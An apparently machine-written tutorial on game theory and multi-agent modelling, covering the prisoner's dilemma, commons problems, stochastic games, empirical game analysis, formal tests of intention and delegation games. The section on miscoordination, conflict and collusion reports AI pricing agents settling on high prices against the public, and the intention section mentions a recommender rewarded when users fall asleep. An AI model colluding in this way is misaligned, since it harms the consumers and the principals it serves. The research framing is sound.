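# How to model interacting agents and predict joint outcomes that none of them intended

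## What these models describe and the terms they use

When several people, firms or programs affect one another, the outcome depends on all of their choices together and can be one that none of them intended. Drivers who each pick the fastest road can jam it, and fishers who each land as much as they can may empty the fishery. Researchers predict such results mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose value to one party depends on what the others choose. Increasingly, they also use simulations in which the parties learn. The usual first example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two prisoners separately and offer each one leniency for testifying against the other.

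Without the story, the game is a small table of numbers. A and B each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. So both defect and earn 1 each, although each wanted 5 and both would have earned 3 by cooperating.

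### The vocabulary

An *agent* is anything that a modeller treats as choosing actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a person, a firm, a program or a trained model. An agent need not have a mind. The *payoff* is the number the modeller assumes the agent is maximising; engineers who train a program on such a number call it a reward. Many agents act for another person or organisation, called the *principal*.

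A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation it can observe. In the table above, the agents observe nothing before choosing, so a policy is just "cooperate", "defect", or a weighted coin toss between them. If A and B met every day, "do whatever B did yesterday" would also be a policy for A, and there would be far more possible policies.

A *joint policy* $(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ consists of A's policy $\pi_A$ and B's policy $\pi_B$. The joint policy and the environment together determine the outcome. One agent's policy is not enough to determine it. For example, defecting earns A 5 if B cooperates but 1 if B also defects.

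A policy is a *best response* if it gives the agent its highest payoff given what the others do. Writing $u_A$ for A's payoff, $\pi_A$ is a best response to $\pi_B$ when

$$u_A(\pi_A, \pi_B) \ge u_A(\pi'_A, \pi_B) \quad \text{for every other policy } \pi'_A.$$

A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others'. We can find one here by checking each cell. From 3, 3, either agent can gain by switching to defection. From 0, 5 or 5, 0, the cooperator can gain by switching. From 1, 1, an agent that switches drops to 0, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is unusually easy to find because defecting is the best response whatever the other agent does. In most games the best response depends on what the others do, so finding an equilibrium is harder.

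Calling a state an "equilibrium" does not imply that it is good. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1978) gives the example of a hanged man, whose body is in equilibrium once it stops swinging, though "nobody is going to insist that the man is all right".

Modellers measure how bad an equilibrium is for the group by its *welfare*, which is the sum of all agents' payoffs unless they state another measure. Under mutual cooperation, welfare is 6. If A switches to defection, A gains 2 and B loses 3, so welfare falls to 5. B's loss is an *externality*, an effect of A's action on someone else that does not enter A's own payoff. If B then defects too, B gains 1 and A loses 4, so welfare falls to 2.

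The result is an *unintended outcome*, meaning that no agent or principal chose a policy in order to bring it about. A and B can still both predict 1, 1 from the table, but predicting it doesn't help either of them, because an agent that cooperates alone gets 0.

### Where the ideas came from

The best-known early account of an unintended joint outcome describes a good one. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith considered a merchant who invests at home rather than abroad only for security and profit. Smith wrote that this merchant is "led by an invisible hand" to serve "an end which was no part of his intention". Smith said only that self-interest "frequently" promotes the interest of society, which is a more limited claim than the one he is known for.

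The prisoner's dilemma can describe two shops, A and B, that "cooperate" by keeping prices high or "defect" by undercutting each other. The shops undercut each other until each makes a profit of 1, which neither wanted, and their customers get cheap goods. The payoff table leaves out the customers. Whether the equilibrium is a failure therefore depends on whose payoffs are added up, and the modeller has to make that choice openly.

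The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the subject its first general treatment in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton listed reasons why actions don't turn out as planned, including ignorance, error, and a wish for the immediate result so strong that people don't consider other consequences. He also warned readers not to equate unforeseen consequences with undesirable ones. Much of the list concerns people who misjudge their situation, but in the prisoner's dilemma the players misjudge nothing and still reach a bad outcome.

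The ecologist Garrett Hardin made that second pattern famous in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, a passage from a 1968 essay. He described a pasture open to everyone, an example that goes back to an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin counted as nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals.

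Taken literally, those figures don't quite produce a tragedy, because the group breaks even if an animal brings in 1 and does 1 of damage in total. The damage has to exceed the gain. Suppose each of ten herdsmen can add an animal that brings him 1 and does 2 of damage, spread evenly across the ten. He nets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 whatever the others do, so he adds it. When all ten do this, each gains 1, bears ten shares of 0.2, and ends up at −1, which makes this a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

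Thirty years later, in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) recalled starting from Smith's model, in which self-serving decisions add up to the best result for everybody, and abandoning it for Lloyd's conclusion. Hardin also conceded that the original paper's biggest error was failing to say that its argument covers only an *unmanaged* commons. Some English pastures had survived because custom limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals. Hardin's Econlib encyclopedia entry mentions this practice, called stinting, and gives toll-free roads as an example of an unmanaged commons.

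The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose *Governing the Commons* appeared in 1990, studied how often people succeed in managing their commons. She and her colleagues went through more than 500 written case studies of *common-pool resources*, which are shared stocks, such as fisheries or groundwater, where whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers in the cases they kept, 33 had rules about who could fish and how. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. The team could use only cases recorded in enough detail, so these proportions don't reliably show how often communities succeed in general. The cases do refute the claim that users can never get out of the trap unaided.

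Laboratory work by Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker shows more precisely where the simple model holds. Eight people divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return depended on how much everybody put in. At the Nash equilibrium they would put 64 tokens into the resource, though they would all earn considerably more at 36. Players who could not talk to each other put in more than 64 and did even worse than the equilibrium. When the experimenters let players meet and talk between rounds, earnings rose a great deal. Nothing they said was binding and the payoffs were unchanged, so the predicted equilibrium was still 64. The equilibrium of a one-off game is a fair first guess for strangers who cannot communicate, but if people can talk, watch each other and punish cheats, a model that omits these abilities will predict ruin too often.

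Schelling's *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* examines what happens when people's plans interact, in cases as ordinary as where they sit in an auditorium. In its best-known model, everyone is content to live beside people of another group but moves away if too few neighbours are of their own kind. The Nobel Prize's *Conflict and cooperation through the lens of game theory* (2005) explains that even rather weak preferences of this sort can produce strongly segregated neighbourhoods. This model also involves an externality, because each move changes the mix of neighbours for everyone near the old home and the new one, and the person who moves doesn't take that into account.

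Schelling's model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not that they caused it in actual cities, since discrimination can produce the same pattern. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America came about. Elwes quotes a passage in which Schelling warns against "jumping to conclusions about individual intentions from observations of aggregates", and equally against guessing the aggregate from what one knows of the individuals.

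### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides what is now the standard classification of bad outcomes among AI agents. It sorts them by whether the agents' objectives are identical, partly shared or opposed, and by whether the people concerned want the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents have the same objective but still fall short of the best outcome they could jointly reach. Two agents who win or lose as a team have the same objective, but two who each want a prize that only one can win are rivals, even though their objectives are symmetric. People seldom have identical objectives, but software agents can, for example when one user sets a planner, an executor and a reviewer to work on a single piece of code.

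Identical objectives remove the prisoner's dilemma. If A and B each maximised the sum of the two payoffs, cooperating would earn 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator and 5 rather than 2 against a defector. Agents with identical objectives can still fail to coordinate when several joint policies are equally good and they pick different ones, as with driving on the left or on the right. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model that is now several generations old. They trained one copy to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, following Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. A high failure rate was largely predictable because the experimenters had taught the copies opposite rules, and the figure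 does not measure how common such clashes are on real roads. But each copy did what it was trained to do, so testing it only among drivers from its own country would have revealed no fault.

*Conflict* covers agents whose objectives differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome of such a game that lies off the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. This includes overfishing as well as war. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 1, 1 is off the frontier. The outcome 5, 0 is on it because A would lose 2 by moving to 3, 3, even though welfare would rise from 5 to 6. An analyst who adds up payoffs and one who checks the frontier can therefore disagree about whether an outcome is a failure.

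*Collusion* is cooperation where people wanted competition. In the example of the two shops, 3, 3 is now the failure and 1, 1 is the outcome the public wanted. The obvious worry is software that keeps petrol prices high. Classifying a failure as collusion doesn't settle whether anyone intended it. Shop owners who privately agree on a price intend the result. But if each owner only tells a program to maximise profit, and the two programs settle on high prices between them, neither owner chose a policy in order to bring that about.

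Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to fade as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion, however, come from a gap between what the agents are after and what people want from the group, and more capable agents may do more damage. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that agents can each be competent at their own objective and still produce a collective result that is inefficient, biased or unstable, so aligning them one at a time does not align the population. Their paper is a research agenda and does not measure how often this happens. The prisoner's dilemma shows that it can happen, since A and B reach a bad joint outcome without either making a mistake.

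### The order of the work

Finding out whether it will happen in a particular case takes a series of steps, which build on one another roughly in this order:

1. Write the interaction down as a game: who the agents are, what each can observe and do, and what each is paid.
2. State what the agents and their principals intended, so that there is something to hold the outcome against.
3. Compute what self-interested agents settle on, and what it costs compared with the best they could do together.
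4. Where the game has several equilibria, work out which to expect.
5. Check whether agents that learn from experience, rather than reasoning from the table, get there at all.
6. Where the game is too large to solve on paper, train agents in a simulated world and watch what they do.
7. Put the prediction to the test on groups of AI agents built from language models.
8. Trace the outcome to its causes, for instance by altering one agent or one rule and running everything again.
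9. Change the rules so that agents who go on pursuing their own objectives produce the outcome people wanted.

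## Writing the interaction down as a game

Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, a fishery or a road network doesn't come with a payoff table, so the modeller has to decide whether a table is the right form and, if so, what belongs in it. *An Overview of Rule Configurations* (Ostrom, 1983) lists the elements that such models share: participants, positions for them to occupy, sets of actions, outcomes, information, control, and costs and benefits.

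Filling in that list means leaving things out. In *Navigating in a Space of Game Views*, Wellman and Mayo (2025) note that every modeller must decide, among other things, how far ahead the agents plan, which other agents to include, and how much detail to keep. They treat any game model as one "view" of a larger situation and suggest comparing several, since one model may be strong where another is weak.

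### One round, many rounds and a changing world

The simplest model is the *one-shot game*, or normal-form game. It has a set of agents $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$, a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent, and a payoff function $u_i(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ that gives agent $i$'s payoff for every combination of actions. Everyone chooses at the same time and then the game ends, so it leaves out reputation, retaliation and anything that builds up or runs down over time. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) recommends this form for problems such as competitive pricing. It recommends a tree of moves, called an *extensive-form game*, for negotiations, where agents move in turn. For auctions where bidders don't know what the item is worth to their rivals, it recommends a *Bayesian game*, which adds each agent's beliefs about the information it lacks.

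In a *repeated game*, the agents play the same one-shot game for several rounds. A policy maps the history so far to the next action, so agents can reward and punish each other. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example, the public goods game. Suppose four players each have one token to keep or contribute. Contributions double, and all four players share the result equally. A contributed token therefore returns only 0.5 to its owner, who could have kept 1. Each player ends the round with 2 if everyone contributes and with 1 if nobody does. The same actions earn the same payoffs in every round, however selfishly the players acted before. That is reasonable for shops that reset their prices every week, but wrong for a fishery, where overfishing in one round leaves fewer fish for the next.

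A *stochastic game* lets the world change. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five ingredients:

$$(N, \mathcal{S}, A, r, T)$$

Here $N$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of states the world can be in, and $A$ the set of joint actions. The reward $r_i(s, a)$ is what agent $i$ earns in one step when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$, and the transition function $T(s, a, s')$ gives the probability that the world then moves to state $s'$. A repeated game is the special case with only one state. Each agent cares about its *return*, the sum of its rewards over time:

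$$G_i = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_{i,t}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and many engineers know them as Markov games. The blog post *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* points out that papers often state the agents' goal as "each agent maximises its own return", which doesn't define a solution. An agent's return depends on the others' policies, so the modeller has to put a condition on the joint policy, for example that it is a Nash equilibrium.

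This model is the natural choice when current actions change what is available later. The modeller must also supply $T$, and a wrong regrowth rate can spoil a prediction as badly as a wrong payoff.

### Four users and a shared stock

Willis and colleagues also define a common-pool resource that is small enough to work through by hand. With four users, the stock $x$ starts at its maximum of 16. In each of 20 rounds, a user either restrains itself and takes $x/8$, or uses the resource intensively ("grabs", for short) and takes $x/4$. If $c$ of the four restrain themselves, they leave a stock of $y = xc/8$, which regrows to

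$$x' = \min\left(y + 2y\left(1 - \frac{y}{16}\right),\ 16\right).$$

In a one-shot model of the first round, restraint yields 2 and grabbing yields 4 whatever the others do. The model therefore predicts that all four users will grab and empty the resource. It also ranks this as the best possible outcome, unlike mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because welfare is 16 if all four grab and 8 if all four restrain themselves. The model contains no externality, because within a round a user's take depends only on the stock and its own choice.

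In the stochastic game, the state is the stock. If all four agents show restraint, they take 8 in total and leave 8, which regrows to $8 + 16 \times 0.5 = 16$. They can repeat this indefinitely, and each collects 40 over 20 rounds. If all four grab, nothing is left to regrow, and each gets only the 4 it took in the first round.

Suppose instead that one user grabs once while the others keep restraining themselves. The four take 10 and leave 6, which regrows to $6 + 12 \times 0.625 = 13.5$. If everyone then shows restraint, the stock climbs back through 14.6 and 15.2 towards 16. Each user takes an eighth of the stock, so each loses about 0.3 in the round after the grab, 0.2 in the next, and 0.7 altogether. The user who grabbed gained 2, so it ends up 1.3 ahead. The other three are each 0.7 behind, and welfare has fallen by about 0.8.

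So grabbing remains tempting, and if the users know when the game ends, they grab in every round. In round 20 there are no later rounds to save stock for, so everyone grabs and gets a quarter of whatever is left. In round 19, a user facing a full stock and three restrained neighbours gets $2 + 16/4 = 6$ over the two rounds by holding back and $4 + 13.5/4 \approx 7.4$ by grabbing. Grabbing also wins with a smaller stock or fewer restrained neighbours, so everyone grabs in round 19 as well. The same comparison then applies to round 18, and so on back to round 1.

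Both models therefore predict that purely selfish users will empty the stock at once. In the one-shot model the users have done as well as they could, but in the dynamic model each gets 4 when each could have had 40, or 42 if they had all waited until the last round to grab.

The dynamic model can also show how users might sustain restraint. Suppose nobody knows which round will be the last, and the other three answer any grab by grabbing in the next round. A user who grabs first then gets 4 and then $13.5/4$, about 7.4 in total, which is less than they would get from four rounds of restraint. Threats of this kind can support many different outcomes, a result known as the folk theorem.

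### What the agents can't see

Fishers can't count the fish. A *partially observable stochastic game* adds a set of possible observations for each agent and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, write the whole model as

$$\langle N, \mathcal{S}, \{A_i\}, T, \{R_i\}, \Omega, \{O_i\} \rangle,$$

where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s reward function, $O_i$ the set of things it might observe and $\Omega$ the observation function. An agent can no longer base its policy on the state. It has to act on what it has observed so far, and even everything that all the agents have observed may not be enough to work out the state. This makes good policies much harder to find.

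*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an extreme case. In its OpenHarvest game, agents gather apples on a grid, and each can see only an 11-by-11 window around itself. An apple's colour and ripeness determine the reward for eating it and how quickly its tree regrows fruit, but the agents don't know the rules that link them. There are 60,466,176 possible sets of rules, and agents can learn which one applies only by eating apples and watching what happens. If they strip the orchard, they may have been selfish, or they may not have understood how it regrows. A model that assumes agents have full information rules out the second explanation, so it is a poor choice whenever ignorance could plausibly have caused the outcome.

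Limited information also affects what agents can do to each other. In the four-user resource, a user learns how many others showed restraint in the previous round but not which ones. It can't single out whoever took too much, so any retaliation hits everyone.

### Populations that follow rules of thumb

An *agent-based model* gives every agent a rule of behaviour and simulates the whole population over time. Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods is an example. The rules don't have to be best responses, and the agents can differ from one another.

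Willis and colleagues use a population model to represent 512 people who each send an AI assistant to play for them. After a set of games, user $i$ looks at the payoff of a randomly chosen user $j$ and copies $j$'s choice of assistant and instructions with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_j - u_i)}},$$

where the payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the two earned the same, $i$ copies $j$ half the time. At the largest possible gap in $j$'s favour the probability is only 73%, so the population drifts towards whatever pays without anyone computing a best response.

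Models like this suit large, mixed populations whose habits change gradually. Their weakness is that a modeller who is free to choose the behaviour can produce an extremely wide range of outcomes, as Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) point out in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*. The behavioural rules therefore need independent support, such as data on how people actually choose. Willis and colleagues leave out brand loyalty and the cost of switching assistants, and they offer their results as indications of risk rather than precise predictions.

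### Causal games

A *causal game* is a graph of what each agent knows and what affects what. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) draws chance events as circles, decisions as squares and the agents' payoffs, called utilities, as diamonds. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before choosing. The other arrows show what influences the chance events and payoffs.

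In one example, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring program then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The graph has an arrow from the worker's temperament to the worker's decision, and another from that decision to the program's. The program's objective is to hire hard workers, but it has information only about their education, so the graph has no arrow from temperament to the program's decision. This is why a degree can serve as a signal of temperament.

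The graph makes it easier to ask what would happen if somebody changed part of the game. The answer depends on whether the agents find out in time to adapt. If someone secretly forces every worker to go to university, the hiring program keeps treating degrees as before. If the government openly allocates university places by lottery, a degree no longer indicates temperament, so when half the workers are hard-working, the program's best response is to hire everyone.

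The same paper applies this to a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers charging renewing customers more than new ones. In the model, two insurers charge new customers £206, which just covers the cost of a policy, and renewing customers £244. The £38 difference equals the cost of switching insurers. When the ban forces each firm to set a single price, one charges £288 and the other £250. Renewal prices rise because 28% of customers never switch, and with a single price the firms do better by exploiting those customers than by competing for the rest. If the regulator also removes the switching cost, everyone pays £224. Hammond and colleagues call the model highly simplified, and it shouldn't be used to judge the real ban. But it shows that predictions about a rule change would be misleading if they held the firms' pricing policies fixed.

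Causal games suit "why" and "what if" questions. Their graphs never need to be larger than the corresponding trees of moves and can be exponentially smaller. A tree is clearer when some lines of play end immediately and others last for several moves.

### Schelling diagrams

With more than two agents, a payoff table soon becomes hard to read. A *Schelling diagram* is simpler because it assumes that each agent either cooperates or defects, and that an agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and how many others cooperate. It plots the payoffs to cooperating and to defecting as two curves against the number of other cooperators.

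*Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) explains how to read one by imagining a newcomer to a group of five, three of whom already cooperate. In the paper's simulated game, the newcomer would earn about 800 by cooperating and 490 by defecting, so it has an incentive to cooperate.

This table presents the diagram for the shared resource, calculated by applying the regrowth rule above for 20 rounds. It assumes that each user commits at the start to either restraint or grabbing in every round.

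| Other users who always show restraint | Payoff to always showing restraint | Payoff to always grabbing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 23.1 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 46.1 |

A user gets more by grabbing if the other three show restraint. If only two of them do, the user gets far more by showing restraint, because a second permanent grabber makes the stock collapse. Three restrained users and one grabber are therefore in equilibrium, with the grabber getting twice as much as each of the others. Four grabbers are also in equilibrium.

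Researchers call the two ends of the diagram *greed* and *fear*. Greed means that a user gets more by defecting when nearly everyone else cooperates, and fear means that a user gets more by defecting when hardly anyone else does. The resource has both, although defecting doesn't yield more in the middle of the range. The diagram also gives the *minimum viable coalition*, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines as the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everybody defected. Here it is two, since two restrained users get 6.2 each and users get 4 each when everyone grabs.

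In a complex simulated world, researchers can't read these incentives directly from the rules, so they measure the curves by running groups with different numbers of cooperators. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports these measurements for both the version of the game that people played and the version used for the model, because their settings differed.

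Guo and colleagues measured their payoff curves with five copies of GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI language model. They told some copies to care about the whole group and the others to care only about their own score. In OpenHarvest, a selfish copy scored more than a cooperative one would have, however many of the others were cooperative. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a shared river. A selfish copy among four cooperative ones scored more than a member of an all-cooperative group, so greed was present. But a lone cooperative copy scored more than a member of an all-selfish group, so fear was absent. The selfish copies were still allowed to clean, so these curves compare two sets of instructions rather than two fixed behaviours.

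A single pair of curves also assumes that the agents are interchangeable. Demir and colleagues give a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If this prisoner betrays a silent partner, the betrayer serves 5 years and the partner serves 3. Comparing their prison terms would suggest that the betrayer was the victim. Drawing separate curves for each agent, and comparing each agent's payoffs only with its own alternatives, avoids this mistake.

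### Building a payoff table from a simulation

A simulation can include far more detail than a payoff table, but it doesn't identify what self-interested agents would do. *Empirical game-theoretic analysis* uses the simulation to fill in a table. The analyst picks a few policies for the agents, runs the simulation many times for each combination, and records the average payoffs. The analyst then looks for equilibria in the table, adds policies that an agent might gain by switching to, and repeats the process.

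Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with three bidders and three items sold one after another. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction of what the next item would add to the value of its winnings: 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. In the table built from 10,000 simulations, bidders earn 51.5 each when all three use 0.3. A bidder who switches alone to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who switches alone to 0.7 earns 28.9, so all three using 0.3 is an equilibrium. When all three use 0.5, they earn 36.8 each, and a bidder who drops alone to 0.3 earns 36.9. All three using 0.5 is therefore not an equilibrium, but the difference is only 0.1, so it would be worth running more simulations before relying on that result.

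The number of policy combinations grows quickly. Three bidders with three policies have 27 combinations, or ten if it doesn't matter which bidder uses which policy. Twenty interchangeable agents with ten policies have 10,015,005. *Learning Parameterized Families of Games* (2023) notes that any change to the environment also requires a new table.

Analysts can check a candidate equilibrium by simulating only the cases where a single agent switches strategy. They can also estimate missing entries from neighbouring ones, with some loss of accuracy. For a bidder using 0.4 against two using 0.3, Wellman and colleagues got 47.85 by averaging the neighbouring entries and 50.48 by simulation.

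### Errors that change the prediction

*An omitted action* can make an outcome look stable when it isn't. The equilibrium of three restrained users and one grabber exists only because the table allows just two policies. If it also allowed "show restraint until round 20 and then grab", each of the restrained users could gain about 0.9 by switching to that policy. The error shows up when somebody finds a profitable move that the model leaves out. Omitting an action can also make a prediction too pessimistic, as leaving out communication would for Ostrom's laboratory groups.

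*Omitted agents* have a similar effect. In a five-bidder version of the auction, bidders earn 37.6 each if all use 0.3, but one who switches to 0.5 earns 39.2, so the equilibrium found with three bidders no longer holds. An analyst can detect this by adding a few agents and solving the game again.

A model with *missing feedback* often predicts totals that the environment couldn't supply. If a modeller treats the resource as a repeated game and keeps the stock at 16 throughout, four users who always grab collect 80 each over 20 rounds. The real stock can provide at most 42 each on average. When feedback is weaker, the totals may look plausible, but a prediction that fits the early rounds and then drifts away from what happens is a sign that feedback is missing.

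*The wrong time horizon* can change the ranking of outcomes. If everyone grabs, each user gets a total of 4 however long the game lasts, whereas if everyone shows restraint, each gets 2 per round. Grabbing therefore gives more over one round, the two are equal over two, and restraint gives more over three or more. It also matters whether the agents know when the game will end, because the backward reasoning that leads them to empty the stock in round 1 has to start from a known last round.

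## Stating what was intended

The users of the shared resource can work out that the stock will collapse if they all grab, and they may grab anyway. An agent can therefore foresee an outcome without intending it, and a payoff table alone doesn't separate the two. Computer scientists have written definitions that do, using causal models like those in the previous section. Under these definitions, an effect wasn't the agent's reason for acting if the agent would have acted the same way had the effect been certain to happen anyway.

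### A test for intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention in three steps. An agent intended an *action* if it had at least one alternative and expected no alternative to turn out better. It intended to *affect* something if, with that thing fixed at the value its action would give it, some alternative would have been at least as good. Writing $a$ for the action, $a'$ for an alternative, $u$ for the agent's payoff and $O$ for whatever the modeller holds fixed, the condition is

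$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \le \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[u(a' \text{, with } O \text{ as it would be under } a)].$$

No set smaller than $O$ may satisfy the condition. The agent intended to *bring about* a particular result if it intended to affect the thing concerned and regarded that result as the best of those it thought possible. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

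*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob, the garage is worth 60, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage leaves him 40 ahead. If he were going to get the payout anyway, he would leave the garage alone and be 100 ahead, so he intends to get the payout. If Alice were going to lose her car anyway, he would still burn the garage, because leaving it alone would earn him nothing, so the loss of the car is a side effect that he foresaw but didn't intend.

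Now suppose Bob believes, wrongly, that the insurer pays for damage to a neighbour's car but not for damage to the garage. He thinks he would get the money without a fire if something else destroyed the car, so he intends to destroy the car as a means to the payout. The fire and the damage are the same in both versions, and only his belief has changed. Both papers also discuss an older philosophical example, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him that way, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

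The condition allows $O$ to contain several things because an agent can have several reasons for one act. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man plants a bomb that will kill two people. Each death is worth 50 to him, and he runs a small risk of prison. If one victim were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. He would lose his reason to plant it only if both were certain to die anyway, so he intends both deaths.

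Ward and colleagues found a fault in the last of the three steps. Imagine a program that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program more than anything else but is beyond its influence. Since Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the best possible result, their definition implies that the program intends the user to fall asleep, and doesn't intend the ordinary viewing that its choices produce. Ward and colleagues instead fix effects only in particular circumstances. For a policy $\pi$, an alternative $\hat\pi$, effects $Y$ and circumstances $W$, they require

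$$\mathbb{E}[u(\pi)] \le \mathbb{E}[u(\hat\pi \text{, with } Y \text{ as under } \pi \text{ in circumstances } W)],$$

with both $Y$ and $W$ as small as possible. They prove that under this definition an agent can intend only effects that it believes it can influence.

Their definition covers a single decision, so to use it in a game the modeller has to hold the other agents' policies fixed. In the shared-resource example, when one user grabs once while the other three show restraint, it takes 4 instead of 2, and the stock regrows to 13.5 instead of 16. If the stock were going to regrow only to 13.5 anyway, the user would still get 2 less by showing restraint, so it would still grab, which makes the depletion a side effect. If the catch of 4 were certain anyway, restraint would be at least as good as grabbing, so the user intends the catch. By contrast, a shop that cuts its prices to bankrupt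 a rival intends the closure, because it would keep its prices high if the rival were about to close anyway.

These verdicts depend on which events the modeller represents as separate variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death, whereas if one variable covers both, that person intends the death as well. Similarly, a modeller who records a user's catch and the loss to the stock as one quantity, "fish removed", would conclude that the user intends the depletion.

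Which effects a person intends also depends on the alternative his action is compared with. Someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend intends both effects if the alternative is having no job. If the alternative is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her.

Both definitions capture what lawyers call direct intent. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers near-certain side effects. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. By that standard, grabbers who were sure the stock would collapse intended the collapse. Agents may all foresee an outcome that none of them directly intended, and calling it unintended doesn't excuse them.

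An analyst usually can't inspect a program's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues suggest fixing the effect in the real environment and watching whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that this test agrees with their definition of intention if the agent responds optimally to every such change and only switches policy for a strict gain. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, so it hadn't been going there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it.

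With language models the test is less reliable, because the experimenter fixes an outcome by describing it in the prompt, and the description can also change other things. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have revealed what the text was, or changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

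### Agents and their principals

The intentions discussed so far are the agent's own. The person the agent acts for and whoever designed the whole system can also have intentions, and an outcome can satisfy one of these parties but not the others.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies principals who each hand their decisions to one agent. A *delegation game* has one set of actions and two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn and a beachfront road.

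| Car 1's route | Car 2's route | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers get 2 and 3. Correcting only car 1 would fix this. If it maximised its passenger's payoff, it would take the beachfront, car 2 would stay on the Autobahn, and the passengers would get 4 and 6.

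Giving agents the right objectives isn't always enough, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Sourbut and colleagues therefore measure four things, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's, after rescaling both to a common zero point and size. It is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- *Individual capability* is how close an agent comes to a best response, where 0 is the worst response available to it.
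- *Collective alignment* is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- *Collective capability* is, for agents that always play best responses, the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the highest possible welfare that they manage to close.
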